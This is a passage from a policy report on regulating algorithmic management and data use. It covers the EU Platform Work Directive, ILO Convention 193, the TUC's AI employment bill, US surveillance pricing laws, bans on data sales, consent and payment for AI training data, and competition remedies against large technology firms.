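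The directive is weakest on the first decision, which it requires "a human being" to make without specifying how carefully. The staff who oversee and evaluate the systems must have competence, training and the authority to override software, but a platform could argue that someone who only approves suspensions isn't among them. Recruiters in the American experiments often followed poor advice from software, and a clerk with hundreds of cases a day would probably do the same. But under the directive the platform has to defend the result in writing, which makes a careless approval riskier.

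Algorithms probably deactivate many workers by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared. The survey relies on what workers reported, and European rates may differ because Texas has no comparable law.

Individual appeals won't reveal a bias that runs through a whole system, so platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. They must change or abandon a system if that is necessary to prevent discrimination. The evaluators are protected from dismissal for doing this work. Such an evaluation might have caught the fault that a court in Bologna found in Deliveroo's software in 2020. The software gave riders worse access to shifts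 if they had missed work, including because of illness or a strike.

Some protections cover only platform workers who count as employees. For example, platforms may not use automated systems to put undue pressure on these workers, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work. A self-employed courier who races through traffic to meet a target could rely on that rule only if she established that she is an employee, so the presumption of employment matters for safety as well as pay.

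### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, Haász (2026) reported two days later in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Lithuania seems to have only just met it, since Simet and Bacciarelli did not count it on 1 December. Italy is the only large country of the four. About ten more governments had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

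A directive binds governments, and workers generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin can ask a court to interpret existing German law in line with the directive, but only as far as the wording of that law allows. Beyond that, she has to wait for Germany to change its law.

Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for adopting rules on whistleblowers late. The threat of a fine may not hurry governments much, since most are late despite the prospect of collecting more revenue. The Commission estimates that misclassified platform work costs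 public budgets across the EU up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions.

Some governments also have doubts about the directive's aim. In November, a French government mission presented 30 recommendations to balance employment with independent work and avoid turning everyone into an employee. France's labour minister had already said the country would be late in implementing the directive. The Polish union Solidarność complained that its government's draft mostly adopts the minimum. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The directive sets minimum standards, so countries with stronger rules don't need to lower them.

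### A worldwide convention

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, unions and employers agree on labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on decent work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention deals with pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management and the correct classification of workers. It covers both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026).

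An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and it carries no fines. Governments that are late in implementing an EU directive despite the threat of fines have little reason to hurry to ratify the convention. It could make more difference in countries that have no rules for platforms, where unions can now campaign for ratification of an agreed text instead of drafting their own.

### From couriers to everyone

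Algorithmic management is no longer limited to apps. In an EU survey from October 2026, 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, according to Aloisi and De Stefano, and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six rich countries, nearly two-thirds of those who used such tools were concerned about the effect on workers, often because they found the software's logic hard to follow or didn't know who was accountable for its decisions.

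In its resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to extend much of the directive to ordinary workplaces. It left out the presumption of employment, since most people in those workplaces are already employees.

| Subject | Platform Work Directive | Parliament's request for all workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Platforms disclose their systems, the data and the main factors by the first working day | Employers give written information on current and planned systems by the first working day, before substantial changes and on request |
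| Banned data | Emotions, private conversations, off-duty data, predictions of union activity, some biometric identification | Emotions, neurological states, cognitive activity, biometric data, private communications and off-duty data, among others |
| Human oversight | A person decides on suspensions and terminations; platforms evaluate their systems every two years | People oversee, at all times, every decision that software makes or supports |
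| Consultation | Platforms consult workers' representatives before changing their systems | Systems that affect pay, evaluation, tasks or hours count as substantial changes to how work is organised |
| Health and safety | No undue pressure on employees | Employers assess the physical and mental risks with workers' representatives, and reduce them where appropriate |

The consultation request could have a large effect. A 2002 EU directive already requires employers above a certain size to consult workers' representatives about substantial changes in how work is organised, with a view to reaching an agreement. An employer can now install scheduling software and claim that it changes nothing substantial. The Parliament's wording would rule out that claim. Workers still wouldn't have a veto, because an employer could go ahead after consulting them, which is why Aloisi and De Stefano want bargaining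 instead.

The requests for human oversight of every decision at all times and for a general ban on biometric data are probably too broad to become law as they stand. Taken literally, the first would require someone to check every rota a scheduling program produces, and the second would prohibit a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door. The Parliament also wants the Commission to assess how the rules would affect competitiveness and small firms before proposing them. The Commission could use that assessment to narrow both requests or to delay its proposal.

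The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants more than rules on software. Its reply to the Commission, which its executive committee adopted on 28 January 2026, calls for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management and AI at work. According to Pape, the ETUC bases this on the principle of the "human in control", roughly that people and not software should have the final say. The other demands include:

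- more collective bargaining, which the ETUC considers the best route to fair pay
- a right to training during working hours
- limits on chains of subcontractors and on labour agencies
- a right to disconnect from work, as part of a campaign against stress
- legal rights to permanent contracts and full-time work

Several of these demands would matter to people affected by AI even though they don't mention it. For instance, an employee whose tasks are automated could retrain during paid working time. But with so many demands, the ETUC may have to give up some to win others.

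Aloisi and De Stefano concentrate on the software and go into more detail. They would require employers to assess a system's risks before installing it and throughout its use, and to suspend it if it causes harm. The person who reviews a decision would have to be independent. Employers would remain responsible for software they bought, and the vendor would also be responsible for its flaws. This addresses a common excuse, in which a manager who doesn't know how a purchased program scores people refers the worker to the supplier, who has no contract with her.

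### Whether existing law is enough

Employers can reply that Europe already has two large laws covering algorithmic management. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act classes AI systems for hiring, allocating tasks and monitoring workers as high-risk. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, argues that jobs in Europe are generally good and better than those in other parts of the world.

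Employers who let software dismiss workers without human involvement already risk heavy fines under existing law. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands had not implemented the Platform Work Directive, so the fine must have rested on older rules, presumably the GDPR.

But the GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Unions and their allies also object that privacy law deals with the wrong problem. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a warehouse system can handle personal data lawfully and still set a pace that wears people out. Research by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, links algorithmic performance monitoring to strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Monitoring may not cause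 the exhaustion, since high-pressure employers may monitor more, but privacy law wouldn't address the problem in either case.

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that develop AI systems. Pape notes that employers who use these systems have to do little more than inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight. This year the EU postponed these employer duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties don't apply to employers whose programs are too simple to count as AI.

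Privacy law may also get weaker. Uber drivers have used their GDPR right to see their data in disputes with the company, and unions fear that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would make this harder. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the ETUC's research centre, concludes that the changes would reduce the data rights of all workers in the EU. Employers can't easily argue that the GDPR makes a new law unnecessary if it loses some provisions that workers rely on.

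Employers have a better case against duplicate requirements. A company with an AI system that scores its staff could need separate assessments under the GDPR, health and safety law and the AI Act, and a new law might add a fourth. This would be harder for small companies without a legal department. A single assessment that satisfies all of these laws may solve the problem, and the Commission has said it could simplify the burdens and clarify how the rules fit together.

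### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission is supposed to respond to the unions and the Parliament in the Quality Jobs Act, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in 2025. Twelve union bodies and 22 employers' organisations answered a first consultation, which ran through December 2025 and January 2026. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

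The European Commission proposed rules on algorithmic management that would make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protect employees from excessive monitoring. It also wants to encourage companies to use AI at work. These aims can conflict, since a duty to consult workers before installing a system will sometimes delay its installation. On the day the second round opened, ETUC said the Commission had chosen the right subjects but wasn't ambitious enough. It also said that only binding law would help, because the Commission often lists guidance and other non-legislative measures among its options.

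The Commission had also not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. In a single directive, support for rules on heat and subcontracting might help the algorithm rules pass, or negotiators might drop the algorithm rules in exchange for keeping the others. Separate directives would avoid such trades but could leave the algorithm rules without enough support.

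The Commission had not published the proposal by 1 December 2026, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters. EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions, organised the rally with the food and transport unions. Their main demands were limits on subcontracting, rules for labour agencies and stronger inspections. Algorithmic management was not among them, although transport and logistics workers have as much experience of it as anyone. If the Commission has to cut something from the act, these unions may fight harder for the other chapters than for the one on algorithmic management.

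Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union federations, fears that the political climate will weaken the EU's new rules on AI at work, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). The large majority for the Parliament's request offers some protection against that, but 153 members abstained even though the request did not commit anyone to a particular text.

### Britain's ready-made bill

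Britain has left the EU, so it does not have to adopt the directive. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's London drivers were "workers", a category between employee and self-employed, and so had rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The ruling set no rules for the software that manages them.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, tried to fill that gap in April 2024 by publishing a complete draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It covered high-risk decisions, such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, about all workers, not only those on platforms. Employers would have had to assess the risks, consult unions before using a system and keep a register of the systems they used. Workers would have had the right to a personal explanation of a decision and to have a human reconsider it.

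The TUC's penalties were tougher than most of what unions have proposed since. A dismissal that relied unfairly on high-risk AI would have been automatically unfair, so a worker could have challenged it in an employment tribunal without depending on a regulator. In a discrimination case, the employer would have had to prove that its system did not discriminate, which would have helped applicants and employees who suspect bias but can't inspect the software.

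The TUC published the bill three months before Labour, the party that unions founded, won a general election. The new government still left it out of its main labour law, the Employment Rights Act 2025. The act also omitted Labour's pre-election promise to make employers consult and negotiate over surveillance technology. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on purely automated decisions, though it kept a right to human intervention. Since that change took effect in February 2026, British workers have had weaker protection against such decisions than when the TUC wrote its bill.

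The TUC changed its emphasis in August 2025 with a strategy for "pro-worker" AI. It asked the government to attach conditions to public money for AI research, so that the results help workers rather than simply replace them, and to give workers more say in how companies introduce the technology. The funding conditions may be easier for ministers to grant because they don't require an employment law. But they would apply only to companies that take the money, and they wouldn't help a worker dismissed on a computer's recommendation.

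## Rules on personal data, pricing and training data

The TUC's bill would have limited what employers do with a computer's recommendation. Other proposals regulate the data that goes into the computer. They would stop companies from using personal data to set a customer's price or a worker's pay, ban the sale of the most sensitive data, or make AI developers get permission and pay for the data they train on. The pricing laws have advanced furthest, and Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all passed one in 2026.

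### One thermometer, three prices

Suppose an online shop pays $10 each for baby thermometers, and three customers each want one. A father searching at two in the morning would pay up to $28, a calmer parent up to $20, and a third, who is short of money, up to $13. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is $20, at which it sells two thermometers and makes a $20 profit.

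Now suppose browsing and purchase records let the shop guess the most each customer would pay. It charges $27, $19 and $12, sells three thermometers and makes a profit of $28. The father pays $7 more than before, the second parent saves $1, and the third can now afford a thermometer. Two of the three customers are better off, but the group as a whole is worse off, because the total gap between what they would have paid and what they did pay shrinks from $8 to $3.

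With surveillance wages, companies use the same method to find the least each worker will accept. Suppose a ride app's records show that one driver refuses any trip below $9, while another, who works late whenever her rent is due, accepts $6. If the app offers each driver only that minimum, the second earns $120 less over 40 similar trips a week.

### Evidence on prices

Proving that prices differ is easier than proving why. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests of the grocery app Instacart by the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union. In each test, held in September 2025, volunteers across the US put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online carts at the same time. The tests covered five Safeway and Target stores. Everyone chose in-store collection (or, for Target, entered the store's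 address), so delivery distance couldn't explain any difference in price. The volunteers took screenshots and stopped before paying. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable records.

About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a box of corn flakes cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69. The total price of a basket varied by about 7%, and in Seattle the same groceries came to $114.34 for some shoppers and $123.93 for others.

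Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7% price difference could amount to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That figure compares a family that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, a family would get higher prices in some weeks and lower prices in others, and much of the difference would cancel out.

The results are consistent with prices being assigned to shoppers at random. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or, in some tests, how often people had used Instacart explained who paid more. They found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. Instacart said the tests were random, involved only ten retailers and used no personal demographic data, according to Engadget's *Study shows that Instacart was charging different amounts for the same items*. A sample of 193 could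 miss a small effect, but the study is evidence of price experiments, not of surveillance pricing. A law against prices based on personal data might not have stopped these experiments.

The experiments still matter because companies learn from them how shoppers react to price. Instacart also advertises tools that target offers at new customers or people living near a competing store. It ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, 13 days after the findings came out, but still lets retailers and food brands test different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

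Evidence that companies use personal data to set prices is thinner. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors over an app that changed prices depending on whether a shopper was inside the store. News reports disagree on who saw the higher price. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, says shoppers in the store did, while Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, cites an investigation in which a television cost $100 more for a shopper in the car park. New York's city council relied on a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Campaigners have long accused Kroger, a supermarket chain, of basing prices on personal data, which it denies.

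Smalley concedes that public evidence is limited, because outsiders can compare prices but can't see how companies set them. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers could settle more than further screenshots of prices would. The commission began a similar study under President Biden but dropped it soon after President Trump returned to office.

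### Evidence on pay

The law professor Veena Dubal brought personalised pay to wide attention with *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), an article about app-based drivers. She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as "the use of granular data to produce unpredictable, variable, and personalized hourly pay". She had studied drivers for nine years and spent thousands of hours talking with workers, according to Boston University's *Behind the Myth of Gig Work Benefits*.

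A driver's income depends on base fares, extra pay at busy times, and bonuses for completing a set number of trips. Dubal's *The House Always Wins* describes Domingo, an Uber driver who needed one more trip, his 96th, to earn a $100 bonus. In other weeks the app offered him no bonus, although his friends got one. Two people could therefore drive the same hours and earn different amounts without knowing why. Dubal writes in Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* that drivers often compare the system to gambling.

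Uber told the radio station WYSU (2023) that it did not personalise fares to individual drivers or consider their race, earnings, past trips or how often they accept work. Lyft called Dubal's paper biased. Uber's statement and Domingo's complaint may both be accurate, because Uber was talking about fares and Domingo about bonuses. Interviews are good evidence of how unpredictable pay affects people, but they can't show which data the app used. Dubal says the companies won't open their systems to researchers.

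### What the pricing laws cover

Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes the terms of the laws in Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and New York. The Colorado terms come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026).

| Measure | What it covers | Main exceptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, HB 895 | Higher food prices for individual shoppers at large food shops and on delivery apps | Promotions, loyalty schemes, subscriptions, differences in cost | In force since 1 October 2026 |
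| Connecticut, Public Act 26-130 | Personalised prices at retailers and delivery services; other online sellers must disclose increases | Discounts, loyalty schemes, offers to win or keep customers, differences in cost | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey, Fair Price Protection Act | Personalised prices for groceries and household supplies | Published discounts, loyalty schemes, differences in cost | Starts 1 August 2027 |
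| New York, disclosure law | Personalised prices generally | Bans nothing; sellers must say that an algorithm used the customer's data | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| New York, One Fair Price Act | Personalised prices generally | Uniform discounts, some insurance and credit | Passed 4 June 2026; unsigned in mid-November |
| Colorado, HB26-1210 | Personalised prices and wages | Published discounts, loyalty schemes, differences in cost; pay based on seniority or tasks | Vetoed 2 June 2026 |

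Maryland's law is the narrowest. It covers only food exempt from the state's sales tax, sold by delivery apps or by food shops of at least 15,000 square feet. Legislators removed a reference to prices for a "group of consumers", so a shop might be able to charge more to a whole category of people, such as those who rarely compare prices. Campaigners complain of another loophole for customers who consent, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gov. Polis's Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech*.

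For a year from February 2027, New Jersey will also bar shops from introducing new electronic shelf labels while the state studies them. The labels let shops change prices within seconds, but everyone at the shelf sees the same price, so they are only indirectly connected to personalised pricing. New York's lawmakers did not restrict the labels, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*.

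Enforcement varies just as much. In Maryland, only the attorney general's office can act, and it must first give a company 45 days to fix the violation. A shop that stops in time owes no penalty, so it can keep overcharging until someone notices. New Jersey treats a violation as consumer fraud, which may allow triple damages. New York's One Fair Price Act would let the attorney general seek customer refunds and fines of up to $5,000 for a company's first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

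All of these laws face the problem that a shopper sees only her own price. New York's disclosure rule should help, but the state's attorney general, Letitia James, complained in January that Instacart had put its notice on a page that customers could reach only through the fine print.

### The trouble with discounts

Economists object that a ban on personalised prices hurts the people who would have paid less. In the thermometer example, one parent would have to pay $1 more and another would go without. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found a similar pattern in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They randomly varied the prices that ZipRecruiter, an online job board, charged its business customers, used the results to predict what each customer would pay, and then tested personalised prices in the field. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalised prices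 raised expected profit by 19%. More than 60% of customers gained by paying less, but customers as a whole lost. Results from one job board's business customers are a poor guide to the effects on families buying food, and competition could change the outcome, since a rival might offer the worried father a thermometer for $20.

Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, vetoed HB26-1210 because, he wrote, it would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026) had urged him to reject the bill because it could apply to routine pricing and pay tools.

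EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replies that the bill exempted many discounts. The exemptions covered discounts for bulk buyers, teachers, loyalty scheme members, people on low incomes and customers who threaten to cancel. Polis knew about them but took "little comfort" in having the state define acceptable discounts, because he feared it would leave some out, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The bill also put the burden of proof on sellers, which would have made them hesitate before making any unusual offer.

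Supporters of bans reply more convincingly that personal data can reveal need as well as wealth. The father in the example pays the most because he is frightened, and a passenger with a dying phone does because she is stranded. Neither is necessarily rich, so economists can't always defend such prices as a way of charging the rich more so that the poor pay less. The Californian state senator Catherine Blakespear also pointed out, in a debate on her state's bill, that shops offered sales and coupons long before they could track anyone.

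Blakespear also worried that companies would inflate their prices and then discount them. In the example, the shop could list the thermometer at $27 for everyone and send two of the parents personal coupons for $8 and $15. All three would pay the same as they did under surveillance pricing, but the shop could claim it hadn't raised anyone's price. Maryland's law, which bans personalised increases and exempts promotions, would probably allow this.

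The One Fair Price Act goes further by requiring discounts to be uniform for everyone who qualifies and limiting the data that sellers may use to award them. Greenberg Traurig thinks most businesses might have to give every member of a loyalty scheme the same benefits. That would stop the coupon trick, but it would also rule out the $12 thermometer. A personalised discount and a personalised increase are the same practice measured from different starting points, so no law can completely ban one and still allow the other. Published discounts for students, pensioners or people on low incomes are a reasonable compromise. They help many of the customers who would gain from personalised prices, without shops needing to know how desperate each customer is.

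### Pay drops out

Colorado's bill was the only one of these measures to cover wages. It would have let a company personalise pay based only on seniority or the tasks a worker had to perform. An app could have paid a driver more for a longer trip, for example, but couldn't have paid her less because she seldom refuses work. The company would also have had to explain the data before hiring workers and let them challenge mistakes in it.

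Polis's main objection, about lost discounts, has little force against the wage rules. A worker who gains from personalised pay earns more than a colleague for the same task, and unions opposed that long before apps existed. But the bill covered both wages and prices, so his veto blocked both sets of rules. The Senate had passed it by only 19 votes to 15, and the legislature had already adjourned when Polis vetoed it, so it couldn't override him. That summer, California's SB 947 also lost its limits on pay based on personal data. Wage rules have fewer natural supporters than price rules, because far fewer people drive for an app than buy groceries.

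### New York and California

Smalley reported on 13 November that New York's One Fair Price Act was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Hochul then decided on 61 other bills. *Full list* (Clark, 2026), published on 23 November, highlights measures on utilities, bees and car buyers but not surveillance pricing, so Hochul had probably not yet acted on the One Fair Price Act.

Campaigners fear that Governor Hochul will sign the act but weaken it. The governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes agreed changes in its next session, which begins in January. Smalley describes this as a power to amend bills unilaterally, but legislators could refuse to pass the changes. They usually know, though, that the alternative was a veto. Hochul has already obtained softer wording for an AI safety bill.

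New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November to ban surveillance pricing online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction and exceptions for genuine discounts. Seattle had banned the practice for groceries a few weeks earlier. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports argued that a city's rules could matter beyond its borders, because a national retailer may find it simpler to use one pricing system everywhere. But the retailer could just as well turn off surveillance pricing only for New York addresses.

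California's AB 2564 passed both chambers but did not become law. The Senate had amended it, so the Assembly had to vote again by midnight on 31 August, and the bill missed that deadline, according to *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk* (Novak, 2026). Retailers had called the bill too broad and welcomed the result. Their trade group, the California Retailers Association, said the state should stop companies from using personal data to charge people unfairly high prices, and suggested starting next year with the points everyone agrees on. Since retailers insist on keeping personalised discounts, a law based on those points would probably be closer to Maryland's than to New York's.

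Surveillance pricing has critics in both parties. At a Senate hearing in August, the Republican Josh Hawley called it "one of the biggest scams in American history". The Democrat Ruben Gallego announced a federal One Fair Price Act on the day the Instacart findings came out, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The FTC proposed a milder approach on 19 August. It said it had no authority to ban personalised prices in all circumstances, but that companies might break the law if they don't tell customers how they use their data.

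### AB 1542 and the sale of sensitive data

Companies need data to personalise prices, and they often buy it from others. California's AB 1542 would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information with third parties. Such information includes a person's precise location, ethnicity, immigration status and message contents. The one exception would have let commercial credit agencies use Social Security numbers to check who owns a business, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

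Under current law, Californians have to opt out of such sales, according to the California State Assembly. Someone who wants to keep her location private must therefore contact companies she may never have heard of. The bill's supporters worried about the government as well as advertisers. They argued, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, that data brokers can identify people who attend protests, and that federal agencies could use such information against immigrants and other communities the state has promised to protect.

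The bill passed the Assembly by 42 votes to 19 in May and the Senate by 31 to 4 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1542*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, calling the "categorical ban" on these practices "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. The Assembly vote was 12 short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

His objection resembles that of the NAI, a trade group for digital advertising companies, which had asked for a veto. The NAI complained that the bill banned sales even when a customer agreed to them, and proposed requiring consent instead. It also argued that a ban would favour the largest platforms. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a company with a popular map app collects locations itself, while a smaller competitor has to buy them. Uber also collects its own trip records, so AB 1542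 would not have stopped it from using them to set prices, as a ban on surveillance pricing could.

Asking for consent would be better than making people opt out, though most people click "agree" without reading. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* argues that selling sensitive data leads to stalking and identity theft, and lists six states that now ban or heavily restrict such sales. Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia acted this year, after Maryland and Oregon. If a ban cripples useful services, the damage should soon be visible in those states.

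### Consent and payment for training data

The left's demands on AI training data concern creative work as much as privacy. The AFL-CIO wants developers to get creative workers' consent and pay them. Members of parliament in Europe share this concern, and copyright dominates what they say about regulating AI.

The EU already has a weak form of consent. Under its 2019 copyright directive, companies may copy works for data mining if they can lawfully access them and the owner has not expressly opted out. An illustrator who objects must opt out in a form that software can read, and she has little control over copies on other people's websites. Meta applied a similar rule to personal data in 2025, when it began training on the public posts of adult users in the EU unless they objected. A German consumer group tried to stop it, but a court in Cologne let the company go ahead.

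Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in the US Senate in July 2025. It would shift the burden to companies by letting people sue those that trained AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without their express consent. Developers correctly reply that they can't contact the author of every web page. The bill would therefore push them towards large archives with a single owner, such as a newspaper group or a record label.

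Some proposals would make AI developers pay for the work they train on. In December 2025, a committee of the Indian government suggested giving developers an automatic licence to train on published work in exchange for royalties. This would spare them millions of separate negotiations, but artists couldn't refuse to have their work used. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would make developers pay for the creative work they use.

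The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit that Anthropic agreed to settle in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. However, the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and that the company was at fault for downloading pirated copies. By that reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book owes the authors nothing more.

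Doctorow shares the artists' dislike of the AI industry but thinks a new copyright over training would do them little good. He argued in his lecture on reverse centaurs that a few publishers, studios and labels control access to the market, so they would make artists sign over the new right as a condition of being published. He would rather give creative workers the power to bargain together across a whole industry. His argument applies best to film and music, where a handful of companies dominate, but an illustrator who sells directly to customers could keep the right and use it.

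### Data dividends and bargaining over data

A data dividend would pay everyone whose data helps companies make money, whether or not they create anything for a living. Newsom proposed one in his first State of the State speech in 2019, but California never enacted it. Andrew Yang, a former Democratic presidential candidate, started a campaign for such payments in 2020. Brazil's state technology company, Dataprev, announced a small pilot in 2025 in which people could sell some of their data through a digital wallet.

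The sums would be small. If OpenAI paid out a tenth of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026, each of its 1.2 billion weekly users would get $2.50 a year. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Why Getting Paid for Your Data Is a Bad Deal* (2020) that payment treats privacy as something to sell, and that people who need the money would be the first to give it up. Companies could also cite a dividend as a reason not to ban the sales.

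Individuals have almost no bargaining power over training data, because a model trained on billions of documents works just as well without any one person's. *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), by the writer and computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, proposes organisations, rather like unions, that would negotiate over the data of many people at once and could withhold it. They would have more bargaining power because a developer would miss the work of, for example, every novelist in the country.

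Hollywood has come closest to trying this. After striking in 2023, actors won a right to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them, and screenwriters won limits on how studios use AI to write scripts. The writers didn't win payment for AI training, and their contract only preserved the union's right to argue that studios may not use its members' scripts for it.

Those unions could strike, and American law requires employers to negotiate with them. People whose data an AI company has taken from the web have neither advantage. If they are self-employed, agreeing on a common price may break competition law. The Protect Working Musicians Act, a House bill by the Democrat Deborah Ross, would remove that risk for independent musicians who negotiate jointly with streaming services and AI developers. It would not require the developers to reach a deal. The musicians would need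 something to withhold to secure one, but developers may already have copied most of their recordings.

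## Competition law and existing law against the large technology companies

Part of the left sees competition law as one of the best ways to restrain AI companies, even though it may also stop self-employed musicians from bargaining together. On this view, most of the harm comes from the power of a few very large businesses, and governments could limit that power with existing laws. The AI Now Institute has the fullest programme of this kind, though much of it would need new legislation.

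### Five companies at every stage

Suppose a start-up wants to sell an AI assistant to accountants. It needs AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs. It can't afford a data centre, so it rents computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It also needs data and a way to reach accountants, who spend their days in office software from Microsoft or Google. Both companies already offer their own assistants in that software.

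The AI Now Institute calls the AI market "rigged". Its 2025 report reproduces a diagram by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that shows Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft throughout the AI supply chain. These companies can use their customers' data to improve their AI and then sell the AI to the same customers. They can also gain control over promising rivals by investing in them or setting the terms of partnerships.

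The diagram shows where the five companies operate, but it doesn't prove that they control the market. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the strongest models and are not among the five. But both grew with money and computing power from companies in that group, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

AI Now, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech published a "zero-trust" agenda in 2023, so called because it does not rely on companies' good intentions. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws at once, write simple prohibitions, and make companies prove that their systems work as claimed and do no harm. Under the more detailed proposals in the 2025 report, developers would have to publish what data they train on and let outsiders test their models. Nuclear plants and other safety-critical sites could use general-purpose models only if the models had passed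 traditional engineering tests.

AI Now prefers bans to audits because it thinks audits tend to strengthen the largest companies and need well-staffed regulators. It would ban uses of AI such as emotion detection, surveillance pricing and replacing public school teachers. California has since adopted narrower versions of the bans on emotion detection and replacing teachers. Most of this agenda would require new laws, apart from the demand to enforce existing ones.

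### Breaking up, blocking, sharing and suing

AI Now's most drastic remedy would stop one company from owning several stages of the AI supply chain. Cloud companies could not sell foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), and chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Google would have to give up its cloud business or its Gemini models. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced, because a railway that owned coal mines had a reason to mistreat rival mines. Sanders's bill for a public fund also has a separation clause.

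Under such a rule, the accountants' start-up could rent computing power from a company that has no competing assistant. But cloud profits pay for a lot of AI research, and an independent laboratory would have to find that money elsewhere.

Courts can already break up a company that has monopolised a market illegally, but they are reluctant to. A federal judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly in advertising technology. In September 2026 the court rejected a breakup and imposed a milder remedy, according to Tech Policy Press' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

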